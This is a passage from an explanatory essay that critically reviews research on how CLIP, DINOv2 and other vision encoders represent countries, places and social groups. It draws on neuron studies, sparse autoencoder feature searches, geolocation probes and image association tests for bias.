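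The team traced some associations to CLIP's text side. They approximated CLIP's calculation to find which image neurons raised a given sentence's score. For "I feel pressured", the contributors included a neuron for Asian culture. To check the approximation, they took the neuron that contributed most to each emotion they illustrated, increased its activation while CLIP processed a blank picture, and confirmed that the score for that emotion rose. They report no similar test for the three associations on OpenAI's list. Audits of CLIP's outputs have separately measured how often such associations lead it to mislabel people or retrieve the wrong pictures.

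### Why one neuron is weak evidence

Many of CLIP's neurons respond to more than one thing. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which suggests that it first responded to similar spellings and then to the associated pictures. Calling it a Philippines neuron would be partly right but very misleading. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that ordinary units in a newer type of CLIP model also mixed meanings, and that features from a sparse autoencoder did so less.

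A neuron with two meanings may also affect the output differently for each. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a larger model from the same family as RN50x4. In these models, each neuron in the last layer contributes to the final embedding through many parallel components called attention heads. When the researchers replaced each neuron's contribution with a single direction in the embedding space, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%, but it stayed at 70.7% when they treated each combination of neuron and head separately. One "butterfly" neuron had a path through one head that responded mainly to clothing with butterflies on it, though even the separate paths often mixed meanings. The gorilla neuron could therefore send different information for people and for gorillas, but nobody seems to have checked.

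The lack of a neuron for a country or ethnic group is also weak evidence that CLIP hasn't learned to recognise it. OpenAI's staff noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. They concluded that CLIP must store this information across many neurons. It probably stores information about many countries and ethnic groups the same way.

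Selection is also a problem, because Goh and colleagues chose which neurons to present and grouped them into families by hand. The counts of region neurons are less affected because they cover the whole layer. But the three associations on OpenAI's list were found by browsing, so they don't show how common such associations are among CLIP's neurons.

### The comparison with earlier classifiers

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP only briefly with an earlier classifier, Inception v1, a network trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. They placed a CLIP neuron for Spider-Man beside a person detector from Inception. The CLIP neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and to the word "spider". The Inception neuron responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

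This comparison is an illustration, not a controlled test. It uses one selected neuron from each network and concerns people, not countries or religions. Inception v1 also learned from category labels, so it isn't an image-only encoder. The team says that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. The study didn't include an image-only encoder, although some already existed and Steed and Caliskan had tested several for social bias in 2020.

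The study also examined an early version of CLIP that had learned to predict the words of captions, and its neurons seemed similar. This suggests that the concepts don't depend on CLIP's particular loss. But both versions learned from captions, so comparing them can't show what would happen without captions. The later comparison with DINOv2 by Stevens and colleagues addresses that question more directly.

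### Later studies of other CLIP models

Goh and colleagues studied convolutional networks trained by OpenAI. Later researchers used other methods and found geographic concepts in CLIP models with a different architecture and training data.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, examined attention heads in a transformer trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web pictures. For each head, they recorded what it added to the embeddings of many pictures. They then searched a list of descriptions for the one that accounted for the most variation, removed that variation, and repeated the search. One head's top five descriptions were all places: the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. Other heads specialised in colours, counting or animals. The method could only find places that were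 on the list, which ChatGPT had written.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied the same model without using any pictures. They split each head's weights into directions and described each direction with phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. In the head that Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled "Geo-locations", one direction matched "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". Two quite different methods found geography in the same head, which is good evidence that it is really there. The list of phrases is coherent partly because the method deliberately favours phrases that resemble one another. The direction also mixes a place with a way of life, as the region neurons do.

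The closest parallel to the region neurons comes from a version of CLIP designed to be interpretable. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained this model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, expanding the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296 and replacing every negative value with zero. After training, fewer than 1% of the numbers were active for a typical picture, so each one could serve as a feature without a sparse autoencoder. Because pictures and texts share these features, the team could name each one by finding which words in a vocabulary of 98,619 activated it most.

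One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food in pictures, and mainly to the names of cities in text. The team saw the same pattern in many other geographic features. The text passes through CLIP's text encoder, so the match can't come from the model reading words in a picture. This shows directly that the model uses a common feature for British places and objects, as the account of CLIP's loss would predict.

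Qin and colleagues also tracked the feature's development using copies of the model saved during training. At first it responded to pictures of British-style houses, and only later to a wider range of places and cultural objects. That order would make sense if the encoder began with things that look alike and captions then connected them to things that don't. But this is only one feature, and others changed far more erratically. One went from responding to goatees to Ryan Gosling to David Beckham. Qin and colleagues caution that findings from their sparse models don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP.

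Few of these studies test whether a model uses its cultural units. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in three multimodal language models for 25 cultural groups, defined mostly by country and language. Switching off the 1% of neurons that seemed most specific to a culture made the models worse at questions about that culture, with much less effect on questions about other cultures. However, all these neurons were in the language model, not the image encoder, and a language model can learn about a country's food and festivals from text alone.

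## Comparing the features of CLIP and DINOv2

Goh and colleagues left open whether an encoder trained without captions would also develop features for countries. In February 2025, Stevens and colleagues searched CLIP and DINOv2 for such features with the same method. They found several in CLIP and none in DINOv2, and concluded that captions lead to knowledge of the world that "purely visual training cannot achieve". The contrast is probably real in some form, but a few hand-picked examples can't support a conclusion that strong.

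### How the search worked

Both encoders were base-size vision transformers, which have 12 layers and represent each patch of a picture with 768 numbers. Stevens and colleagues ran ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures through each encoder, recorded the patch activations at layer 11, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on 100 million activations from each. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 numbers in each activation. Patch size differed slightly (16 pixels for CLIP, 14 for the released DINOv2 models), but this seems unlikely to matter much here.

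The autoencoders used the encoding and decoding equations given earlier. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the values of all the features. The number $\lambda$ sets the cost of using a feature, so a higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The team tried three values of $\lambda$ and three learning rates, and chose among the results by looking at the features. That is a sensible way to get features that people can recognise, but it lets the researchers' expectations influence which autoencoder represents each encoder.

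To find a feature, a researcher picks a picture and marks some patches, such as those showing a flag. The software adds up each feature's values over those patches, ranks the features by total, and shows the existing pictures that activate the top features most strongly. This search finds only features connected with pictures someone tried, so it can't show how many of the 24,576 features concern countries.

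### Countries and accidents

Stevens and colleagues describe three country features in CLIP and one for accidents:

| CLIP feature | Responds to | Does not respond to | Closest DINOv2 feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (6909) | Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag, Copacabana's pavement | Machu Picchu, the Argentinian flag | 9823, which responds most to lamps |
| Germany (13871) | The Brandenburg Gate, national team uniforms, Oktoberfest | Other European landmarks and sporting events, the Belgian flag | None shown |
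| United States (7622) | National symbols, a portrait of George Washington | A portrait of Louis XIV | None shown |
| Accidents (20652) | Car and plane crashes, cartoon crashes, damaged metal | None shown | 9762, which misses some of the examples |

The German feature responds to both a monument and sports pictures, a grouping that CLIP's loss seemed likely to encourage in the example of the three-picture batch. The Belgian flag is a good control because it has the same three colours as the German flag, so the feature can't simply be detecting black, red and yellow. The portrait of Louis XIV shows that the American feature doesn't simply detect old portraits.

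The controls for Brazil are weaker. Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag look quite different from Rio, so a feature that detected only the look of Rio would not respond to them either. Lisbon's Rossio square would be a harder test, since its pavement has a wave pattern like Copacabana's.

Stevens and colleagues report finding no comparable country features in DINOv2, but Brazil is the only country for which they show the search.

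The accident feature is relevant to countries because national symbols also appear in many styles, such as a flag on a shirt or a landmark on a cartoon map. In DINOv2, the team found features for parts of accident scenes, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered both photographs and drawings. Qin and colleagues found similarly broad features in their sparse version of CLIP, where the pictures that most activated the "dog" and "cat" features included photographs, abstract logos and printed words. However, the accident feature responds to damaged metal in general, so it groups images partly by appearance.

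### What a missing feature means

An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the loss most. Suppose that a concept adds an amount $a$ to a share $p$ of the patches, in a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature for it, the error on each of those patches is $a^2$. With a feature of value $f$, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The average saving over all patches is then

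$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$$

The value of a feature therefore depends on how often the concept occurs and, more steeply, on how strongly the encoder represents it. When $\lambda$ is small, halving the strength cuts the value to about a quarter. ImageNet has categories for table lamps and lampshades but none for Brazil, so $p$ must be tiny for Brazil, and an autoencoder loses little by leaving Brazil out.

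However, CLIP's autoencoder learned from the same ImageNet pictures and did produce a Brazil feature, so the shortage of Brazilian pictures can't explain the difference by itself. The simplest explanation is that Brazil accounts for more of the variation in CLIP's activations than in DINOv2's. This is the best-supported part of the study's conclusion, but it concerns only how prominent the information is, and a linear probe might still find it in DINOv2.

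Autoencoders often miss even ordinary categories. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet pictures and looked for features matching the categories in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled regions as "person", "toilet" and so on. They scored each match by average precision, which is 1 if a feature ranks every patch of a category above all other patches. With a standard autoencoder, only 26% of the categories had a feature that scored at least 0.3, a fairly low bar.

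A different type of autoencoder, which trains several nested lists of features at once, raised that share to 40%. Both autoencoders were applied to the same image encoder, which means that many of the features the first one missed were present in the encoder. The encoder was DINOv3 rather than DINOv2, but there is little reason to think that an autoencoder trained on ImageNet would be better at finding features for countries than features for furniture.

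Chance also affects which features appear. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports on autoencoders trained for CLIP, SigLIP and two other image-text models. When the researchers retrained them with different random seeds and different mixtures of images and text, the common features stayed mostly the same, but the rare and specific ones could change drastically. A Brazil feature learned from ImageNet is surely rare and specific, so retraining with a new seed might remove it from CLIP's autoencoder or produce one in DINOv2's. Stevens and colleagues don't report repeating the search with new seeds.

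### Patches and whole pictures

Stevens and colleagues trained their autoencoders on individual patches, which CLIP and DINOv2 use differently. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected several encoders to a language model whose features already had text labels. They took the features that a picture activated most, kept those whose labels named a visible object, such as a cat, and checked whether the patch with the strongest response lay within the object's bounding box. With the smallest language model they tested, the patch was inside the box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20.1% of the time for CLIP. I-JEPA, another image-only encoder, scored 70.2%.

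DINOv2's embedding of a patch mostly represents what is in that patch, while CLIP's often carries information about the rest of the picture. The country is usually a property of the whole scene, so a search through patches is more likely to find it in CLIP, even if DINOv2's embedding of the whole picture also contains it. Training an autoencoder on whole-picture embeddings from both encoders would allow a fairer comparison.

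The spread of information in CLIP also makes its features harder to interpret. In *Beyond Semantics* (2026), Ro, Choi and Kim took two crops of the same picture, one patch apart, and compared where each feature responded in the area they shared. Most features stayed close to the same content, but a distinct group moved unpredictably. Removing each group from the activations had a different effect, so the team concluded that the stable features mainly carry local detail and the unstable ones information about the whole scene. If the Brazil feature is unstable, it might be responding to the whole scene even when the highlight falls on the flag.

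Even with a better search, a Brazil feature found only in CLIP might not come from the captions, because the two encoders learned from different pictures.

### What the suppression experiments tested

When Stevens and colleagues change a feature's value to test its name, they also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the new activations are

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(f'(x) - f(x)\big)$$

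where $f'(x)$ is the edited list of features. If the edit sets one feature to zero, it subtracts only that feature's contribution and leaves the rest of $x$ alone.

In one test, the team trained a linear classifier on CLIP to recognise 200 species of bird. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another test, they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2. A classifier that labels each part of a scene then changed its label for the sand to "earth, ground" or "water", while its other labels hardly changed.

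These results are good evidence that the method can identify features that affect an output. But they are individual examples without a success rate, and both they and the two public demonstrations from Stevens and colleagues concern birds and parts of scenes. The team reports no such test of the Brazil, German or American features, so the name "Brazil" is based only on the pictures that activate the feature. A test would be easy to run on CLIP. A researcher could suppress the Brazil feature and check whether CLIP becomes less likely to match Brazilian pictures with "a photo from Brazil", while its scores for Peruvian pictures and "a photo from Peru" stay the same.

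The scene experiments also show that DINOv2 forms many recognisable categories without captions. The team found features for paintings, toilets, beds and cars, and suppressing each one removed the corresponding label (the "car" feature also removed a van). DINOv2 has therefore learned more than textures and colours. Compared with CLIP, it plausibly lacks single features for things that belong together but look different, as we would expect from its loss function.

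### One set of features for several encoders

Stevens and colleagues had to match features between two separate autoencoders by hand. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by training a single set of 6,144 features for three encoders at once: DINOv2, the image-text encoder SigLIP, and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures.

At each training step, the software chooses one encoder at random, converts its activations into the shared features, and uses those to reconstruct the activations of all three encoders for the same pictures. If the chosen encoder is $i$, the loss is

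$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}\big)\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

where $A^{(j)}$ holds the activations of encoder $j$, $\Psi^{(i)}$ converts encoder $i$'s activations into shared features, and $D^{(j)}$ converts the features back into activations for encoder $j$. The double bars measure the total size of the error. The loss can be small only if a given feature means roughly the same thing in all three encoders.

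The team then measured how evenly each feature's activations were spread over the encoders. If $p_i$ is the share that comes from encoder $i$, the measure is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

A feature's score is 1 when the three encoders activate it equally often, 0.63 when two do so and the third never does, and 0 when only one activates it. More than 1,000 features scored at or near 1. A second group scored about 0.6, and few features scored below 0.2. The three encoders therefore share many features despite their different training, although the method makes shared features more likely.

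The few features used only by DINOv2 mostly concern geometry. Some respond to lines converging on a vanishing point, to scenes photographed at an angle, or to groups of objects at different depths. Others respond to the top faces of boxes or the rims of domes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to DINOv2's training on crops and hidden patches.

Several of the features used only by SigLIP respond to both objects and related writing. One responds to star shapes and to the printed word "star", even when only some of its letters are visible. Another responds to musical instruments and notes. The autoencoder never received activations from SigLIP's text encoder, so these links must come from the image encoder. These features resemble the region neurons that respond to both a country's scenery and its written name.

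Thasarathan and colleagues' results therefore support the broader contrast between the two kinds of training. However, none of the features they describe concerns a country, and their method would probably miss a country feature that was specific to SigLIP. Such a feature would help to reconstruct only one of the three encoders, so training is less likely to produce it. Their list of features is also only a quarter as long as the one Stevens and colleagues used, and both lists come from ImageNet pictures.

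The shared features explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations on ImageNet but only 61% in SigLIP's. Much of what is particular to SigLIP, possibly including how it represents countries, may lie in the remaining 39%. The team also compared the shared features with those of autoencoders trained on each encoder separately. Only 26% of the shared features had a close match in DINOv2's separate autoencoder, and 23% in SigLIP's. Training the autoencoders differently thus produced largely different features from the same encoders, which is another reason not to read much into the absence of a single feature.

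### A larger search of DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined only DINOv2, but in much more detail, using 32,000 features. Ordinary autoencoders give inconsistent results from one run to the next, so the researchers made each feature's direction a weighted average of real activations, which makes the features more stable.

Different tasks relied on different features. The features that mattered for estimating distance formed three families of depth cues, and those that mattered for dividing a picture into regions responded to boundaries. These findings agree well with the geometric features that Thasarathan and colleagues found.

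DINOv2 also classifies pictures using what the team calls "Elsewhere" features, which respond everywhere in a picture except on a particular object. Such a feature contains information about the object, but the patches it highlights all show background. Someone naming features from their highlighted patches could easily mistake it for a feature for grass or walls. A manual search may therefore miss concepts that DINOv2 has.

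Fel and colleagues also question whether DINOv2 represents each concept as a single direction. They hypothesise, with some supporting evidence, that each patch combines a few prototypes, so that a patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would be a region around certain prototypes. If this is correct, DINOv2 might represent Brazilian scenes as a region that no single feature of an ordinary autoencoder would capture. The same could be true of CLIP, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why CLIP has a Brazil feature, but it is another reason why failing to find one in DINOv2 is weak evidence that DINOv2 doesn't represent Brazilian scenes.

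### Counting cultural features

No published comparison up to late 2026 appears to have counted the cultural features in CLIP and DINOv2, though a count would be much better evidence than examples. Lack of software is no longer much of an obstacle, since the open-source toolkit *Prisma* (2025) includes more than 80 trained autoencoders for base-size CLIP and DINO models.

Kravets and colleagues describe every encoder with the same labelled features, which is close to what a count of cultural features requires. For the localisation test, however, they kept only labels for objects they could find in a picture and discarded broad or abstract ones, which presumably removed most labels about countries or religions. In addition, the layer connecting each encoder to the language model was trained on captioned pictures, so a cultural feature found this way might partly reflect those captions.

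A count would also depend on how researchers decide that a feature is meaningful. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of meaningfulness on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier, with three types of autoencoder. For one measure, a language model reads short captions of image patches together with a feature's activations, and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

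SigLIP's features scored higher than DINOv2's on ImageNet pictures with a standard autoencoder (0.35 against 0.28), but lower with a matching pursuit autoencoder (0.32 against 0.43). DINOv2's features scored higher on a second measure, based on how similar the pictures that activate a feature are, in all nine combinations of autoencoder and dataset. The two measures did not correlate. A researcher could therefore conclude that either encoder has the more meaningful features, depending on the autoencoder and the measure.

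Neither measure suits national concepts very well. The first relies on captions that describe only textures, shapes and colours, so the language model would be unlikely to identify both a gate and a football shirt as German. The second would probably give a feature a low score for grouping pictures that look different, which is what a country feature should do.

A more suitable count would start with pictures labelled by country, with the same subjects for every country, such as streets, kitchens, markets and football crowds. Researchers would measure how well each feature in both encoders separates one country from the rest, and repeat this with several autoencoders for each encoder. They would also need to choose the best features on one set of pictures and test them on another, because with so many candidates some will succeed by luck. If 24,576 features ranked five Brazilian and five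 Peruvian pictures at random, nearly 100 of them would put all five Brazilian pictures first.

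## What image-only encoders encode about places and people

A linear probe can detect information that has no feature of its own, so it is better than a feature search for checking whether image-only encoders represent countries at all. Such probes date back to CLIP's release, and they detect a fair amount of country information in encoders trained without captions. The evidence about people is much weaker because most of it comes from association tests with only a few pictures per group.

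### Guessing the country of a photograph

To test CLIP, Radford and colleagues built a dataset called Country211. They took photographs with GPS coordinates from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr uploads, and kept the 211 countries and territories that had at least 300. For each one they used 200 pictures to train the probe and 100 to test it. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time. They then fitted linear probes to many published encoders, including several trained without captions:

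| Training | Encoder | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures with object labels | Standard ResNet | 11.9% |
| ImageNet pictures alone | SimCLRv2 (five models) | 16.1–18.4% |
| Instagram pictures with object hashtags | ResNeXt (four models) | 17.5–19.3% |
| 15 million web pictures with captions | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 17.3% |
| 15 million Flickr pictures with captions | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 23.1% |
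| 400 million web pictures with captions | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 25.3% |
| 400 million web pictures with captions | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 42.9% |

CLIP's ResNet-50 beats SimCLRv2, an image-only method, by at least 6.9 points, but it was trained on about 300 times as many pictures. When trained on only 15 million pictures, the same network scores 17.3%, no better than SimCLRv2. This comparison is also uneven, because most of the SimCLRv2 networks were larger than a ResNet-50 but were trained on ImageNet, which is less than a tenth the size of the reduced CLIP set. The full CLIP model's advantage could come from captions, the number of pictures, or both.

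The comparison between Flickr and the web is much cleaner, because both models had the same network and the same number of pictures, all with captions. The Flickr model scored 5.8 points higher. Country211 also comes from Flickr, so training on similar photos probably helps. Oddly, the two models scored about the same (5.2% and 5.3%) in zero-shot classification, which relies on the text encoder to match pictures to country names. The Flickr pictures seem to have added country information to the embeddings without strengthening its connection to those names.

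The network matters more than any of this. ViT-L/14 learned from the same 400 million pairs as the ResNet-50 and scored 17.6 points higher.

If text helps an encoder learn about countries, the text probably also has to relate to countries. The ResNet trained on ImageNet's labels did worse than SimCLRv2, which was trained on the same pictures without labels. This may be because object labels reward an encoder for treating a Peruvian bus and a Norwegian bus alike. The Instagram models were trained on far more pictures, along with their hashtags, but the hashtags were related to ImageNet's categories, and the models hardly did better than SimCLRv2.

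CLIP's clearest advantage is that it can name countries without labelled examples. Its ViT-L/14 model matched 32.7% of the test pictures with the right country name, while the best of the five SimCLRv2 probes scored 18.4% with 200 labelled pictures per country. An encoder trained only on pictures can't name a country until someone supplies labels, however much country information its embeddings contain.

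### DINOv2 on street photographs

SimCLRv2 is a weak example of image-only training by current standards, and ImageNet is poorly suited to teaching geography. In *OpenStreetView-5M*, Astruc, Dufour and colleagues (2024) tested DINOv2 on a much larger set of 5.1 million street photographs from 225 countries and territories. They argue that Flickr collections are badly suited to testing geolocation because many of the pictures show food, pets or friends. They estimate that 35% of the pictures in one widely used Flickr test contain no usable clue to location, and that about 4% of their own are hard or impossible to place.

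Astruc and colleagues also tried to rule out accidental clues. Players of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing locations, can recognise Google's street pictures of Ghana by duct tape on the camera car's roof rack, and a classifier could learn to do the same. The researchers therefore kept every training picture at least 1 km from every test picture and never split one continuous drive between the two sets, though the same car may still appear in both on different days.

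For each frozen encoder, they trained a small neural network to predict latitude and longitude, then checked whether the predicted point fell in the right country. All the encoders below are of the same size and type (ViT-L/14):

| Encoder | Training pictures | Correct country | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LAION-2B | 44.8% | 2,358 km |
| DINOv2 | DINOv2's own collection | 46.9% | 2,233 km |
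| CLIP | MetaCLIP | 49.7% | 1,888 km |
| CLIP | DataComp | 50.6% | 1,964 km |
| CLIP | OpenAI's own collection | 53.3% | 1,688 km |

DINOv2 beats the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B but does worse than the other three, so these results only partly support Astruc and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's training works better than DINO's. The best and worst CLIP models are 8.5 points apart, while DINOv2 is 6.4 points behind the best. In this test, the choice of captioned collection therefore matters at least as much as whether the model was trained with captions.

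None of these percentages is an upper limit on the information in the embeddings. A smaller CLIP model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 56.3% when the network trained on its embeddings chose the country directly instead of predicting coordinates. DINOv2's accuracy would probably rise too. These small networks are also nonlinear and learned from 4.9 million labelled pictures, so they can extract information that a linear probe on Country211 would miss.

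DINOv2 clearly contains a lot of information about countries, even though Stevens and colleagues found no Brazil feature in it. These results are compatible because a classifier can combine many small clues without needing such a feature.

DINO models are also very good at recognising individual places. In Meta's tests, the encoders had to find other photographs of the same Oxford building. On the hard version, DINOv2 scored 58.2 and DINOv3 60.7 out of 100, against 25.1 for SigLIP 2, which learned from captions. But an encoder can recognise a landmark without having any concept of its country.

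Text in images complicates any comparison that includes DINOv3. On a logo recognition test, DINOv3 scored 86.0%, up from 52.9% for DINOv2 and not far below the 93.2% of a recent image-text encoder. Shop signs and number plates often reveal the country, so a good result for DINOv3 could come from lettering rather than anything cultural in the scene.

Image-only encoders probably also learn more geography from more varied pictures. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, argue that image-only training can pick up whatever varies in its pictures. ImageNet is a collection of objects, so encoders trained on it mostly learn about objects. The team trained SEER, a 10-billion-parameter network, on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram pictures from outside the European Union. A sample of 10 million came from 192 countries.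 They report that SEER learned about geographic location from visual content alone, which agrees with the DINOv2 results.

### Associations with ethnicity, religion and race

Stereotypes can get into an encoder even without captions. Steed and Caliskan looked for them in SimCLRv2 and OpenAI's iGPT, two encoders trained on ImageNet without its labels. iGPT learns by predicting each pixel from the ones before it and accepts only images of 32 by 32 pixels.

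They converted 15 Implicit Association Tests into picture tests, using the original pictures where they existed and mostly Google Images searches where they didn't. These are the effect sizes for the tests on ethnicity, religion and race, with *p*-values in brackets. A positive value means the first group lies closer to the first attribute than the second group does.

| Groups | Attributes | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
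|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, Arab-Muslims | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
| Christianity, Judaism | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 0.37 (0.25) | 0.36 (0.26) |
| European Americans, Asian Americans | American, foreign | 6 | 0.25 (0.34) | 0.47 (0.21) |
| European Americans, Native Americans | US, world | 8 | −0.33 (0.73) | −0.19 (0.65) |
| European Americans, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |
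| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| White people, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |

Both encoders placed pictures of Arab-Muslims closer to the unpleasant pictures, the strongest result for an ethnic or religious group. But the test combines an ethnicity with a religion, so it can't separate the effects of ethnicity, religion and clothing. Both encoders also associated Black people with weapons, though the evidence for iGPT is weak.

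The tests closest to nationality found no reliable association. With six or eight pictures per group, they could have detected only a very large one, so they are weak evidence on whether the encoders associate Asian Americans with foreignness.

The result of the race test also depends heavily on the pictures. With six pictures per group, iGPT placed African Americans slightly closer to the pleasant pictures, though this could easily be due to chance. Steed and Caliskan then collected 40 new pictures each of White and Black people, and the same encoder gave a strong result in the opposite direction (*d* = 1.16, *p* < 0.001). The larger test is more trustworthy, but its pictures also came from different sources, and there is no way to tell how much that contributed to the change.

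They also used the new pictures to study combinations of race and gender. iGPT placed White men closer than Black men to the pleasant pictures (0.88), and the difference between White women and Black men was larger (1.46). For White women and Black women, their table lists 1.51 with a very low *p*-value, but they call the result insignificant in the text.

Their explanation is that image-only encoders learn from what appears together in pictures. One of the pleasant pictures shows a wedding. If ImageNet contains more White people than Black people in wedding clothes, an encoder could associate White people with pleasantness without processing any text. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and there is a more mundane explanation for at least some of the results.

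### Untrained networks have "biases" too

In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran 39 association tests on 11 image-only encoders. All used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet, so the main difference was the task each encoder had learned. They counted a bias when a test gave *p* < 0.01, which chance alone should produce in fewer than one of the 39 tests.

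An encoder trained to tell how far a picture has been rotated had no biases by this standard. ODC, which was trained by repeatedly sorting pictures into clusters, had two. Contrastive encoders had between 8 and 12. The team calls methods contrastive if they match altered copies of the same picture, as SimCLR and BYOL do. BYOL is closely related to DINO, which also trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself.

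The number of biases did not consistently rise with an encoder's accuracy. ODC classified ImageNet images slightly more accurately than NPID, a contrastive method (57.7% against 56.6%), but had far fewer biases. An encoder trained to work out the relative position of two image patches was among the least accurate, yet had as many biases as the contrastive ones. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that contrastive training exaggerates chance resemblances between pictures of a group and pictures of an attribute.

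They also tested an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights, and it too had many biases. To find out why, they retested 13 of these biases after randomly rearranging the pixels in the pictures of the target groups, which destroys every face and object and leaves only the overall mix of colours and brightness. Eleven of the 13 biases remained.

Brightness is the likely cause, because the pleasant pictures are brighter than the unpleasant ones, and pictures of light-skinned people are brighter than those of dark-skinned people. An association test on such pictures can give a large *d* without any social content. Steed and Caliskan warned that the test might respond to something other than the intended category, as it evidently does here.

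Brightness can't fully explain the biases. The rotation encoder received the same pictures and had no biases in its final embeddings, while the contrastive encoders had more towards their final layers, so training clearly changes the result. But a *d* of 1 from a trained encoder is little evidence of learned bias unless an untrained one scores much lower on the same pictures, and most audits don't report that comparison.

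### Opposite associations from the same pictures

A count of biases doesn't show their direction, so Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, compared the signs of the effect sizes across six image-only encoders. Five learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and MoCo learned from standard ImageNet. DINO, MoCo and MSN learn by matching different views of a picture, while BEiT, iGPT and MAE learn by predicting missing parts of it.

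| Group compared | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab-Muslims | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Jews | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Asian Americans | −0.86 | −0.75 | 0.33 | 0.02 | −1.02 | −0.29 |
| Native Americans | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
| African Americans | 0.49 | 1.10 | −0.78 | 1.28 | 0.54 | −0.81 |
| Dark-skinned people | −0.13 | −0.11 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

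A positive value is unfavourable to the group in the first column, or, for Asian Americans, places them closer to the "foreign" pictures. The Native American test gives 0.84 for DINO and −1.15 for MAE, although both encoders learned from the same pictures. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that biases don't come from the training data alone and that the training objective can reverse them. (Their own example is MAE and MoCo, but their table has both of those on the same side.)

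Their results also give reason to doubt that conclusion. They tested two versions of DINO that differ only in the size of the patches the network divides a picture into. On the Asian American test, the version with 16-pixel patches scored −0.86 and the one with 8-pixel patches scored 0.32. The three sizes of iGPT scored −1.02, −0.62 and 0.41. If changes this small can reverse the sign, a difference between DINO and MAE is weak evidence about their training objectives.

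Even repeating a test on the same encoder can give different results. On the test that pairs Black people with weapons, the largest iGPT scored 0.86 when Steed and Caliskan ran it but only 0.13 when Brinkmann and colleagues did. The two teams may have taken embeddings from different layers. Either way, these tests are too unstable to support claims about how one encoder treats one ethnic group.

The skin-tone test gives more consistent results. All three encoders that predict missing parts of a picture placed light-skinned people closer to the pleasant pictures, and none of the encoders that match views did. Steed and Caliskan's results follow the same pattern, with 1.26 for iGPT and −0.19 for SimCLRv2. This pattern would be expected if the test mostly measures brightness. An encoder has to represent brightness to fill in missing parts, but methods that match views usually change the colours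 at random, which teaches the encoder to ignore them.

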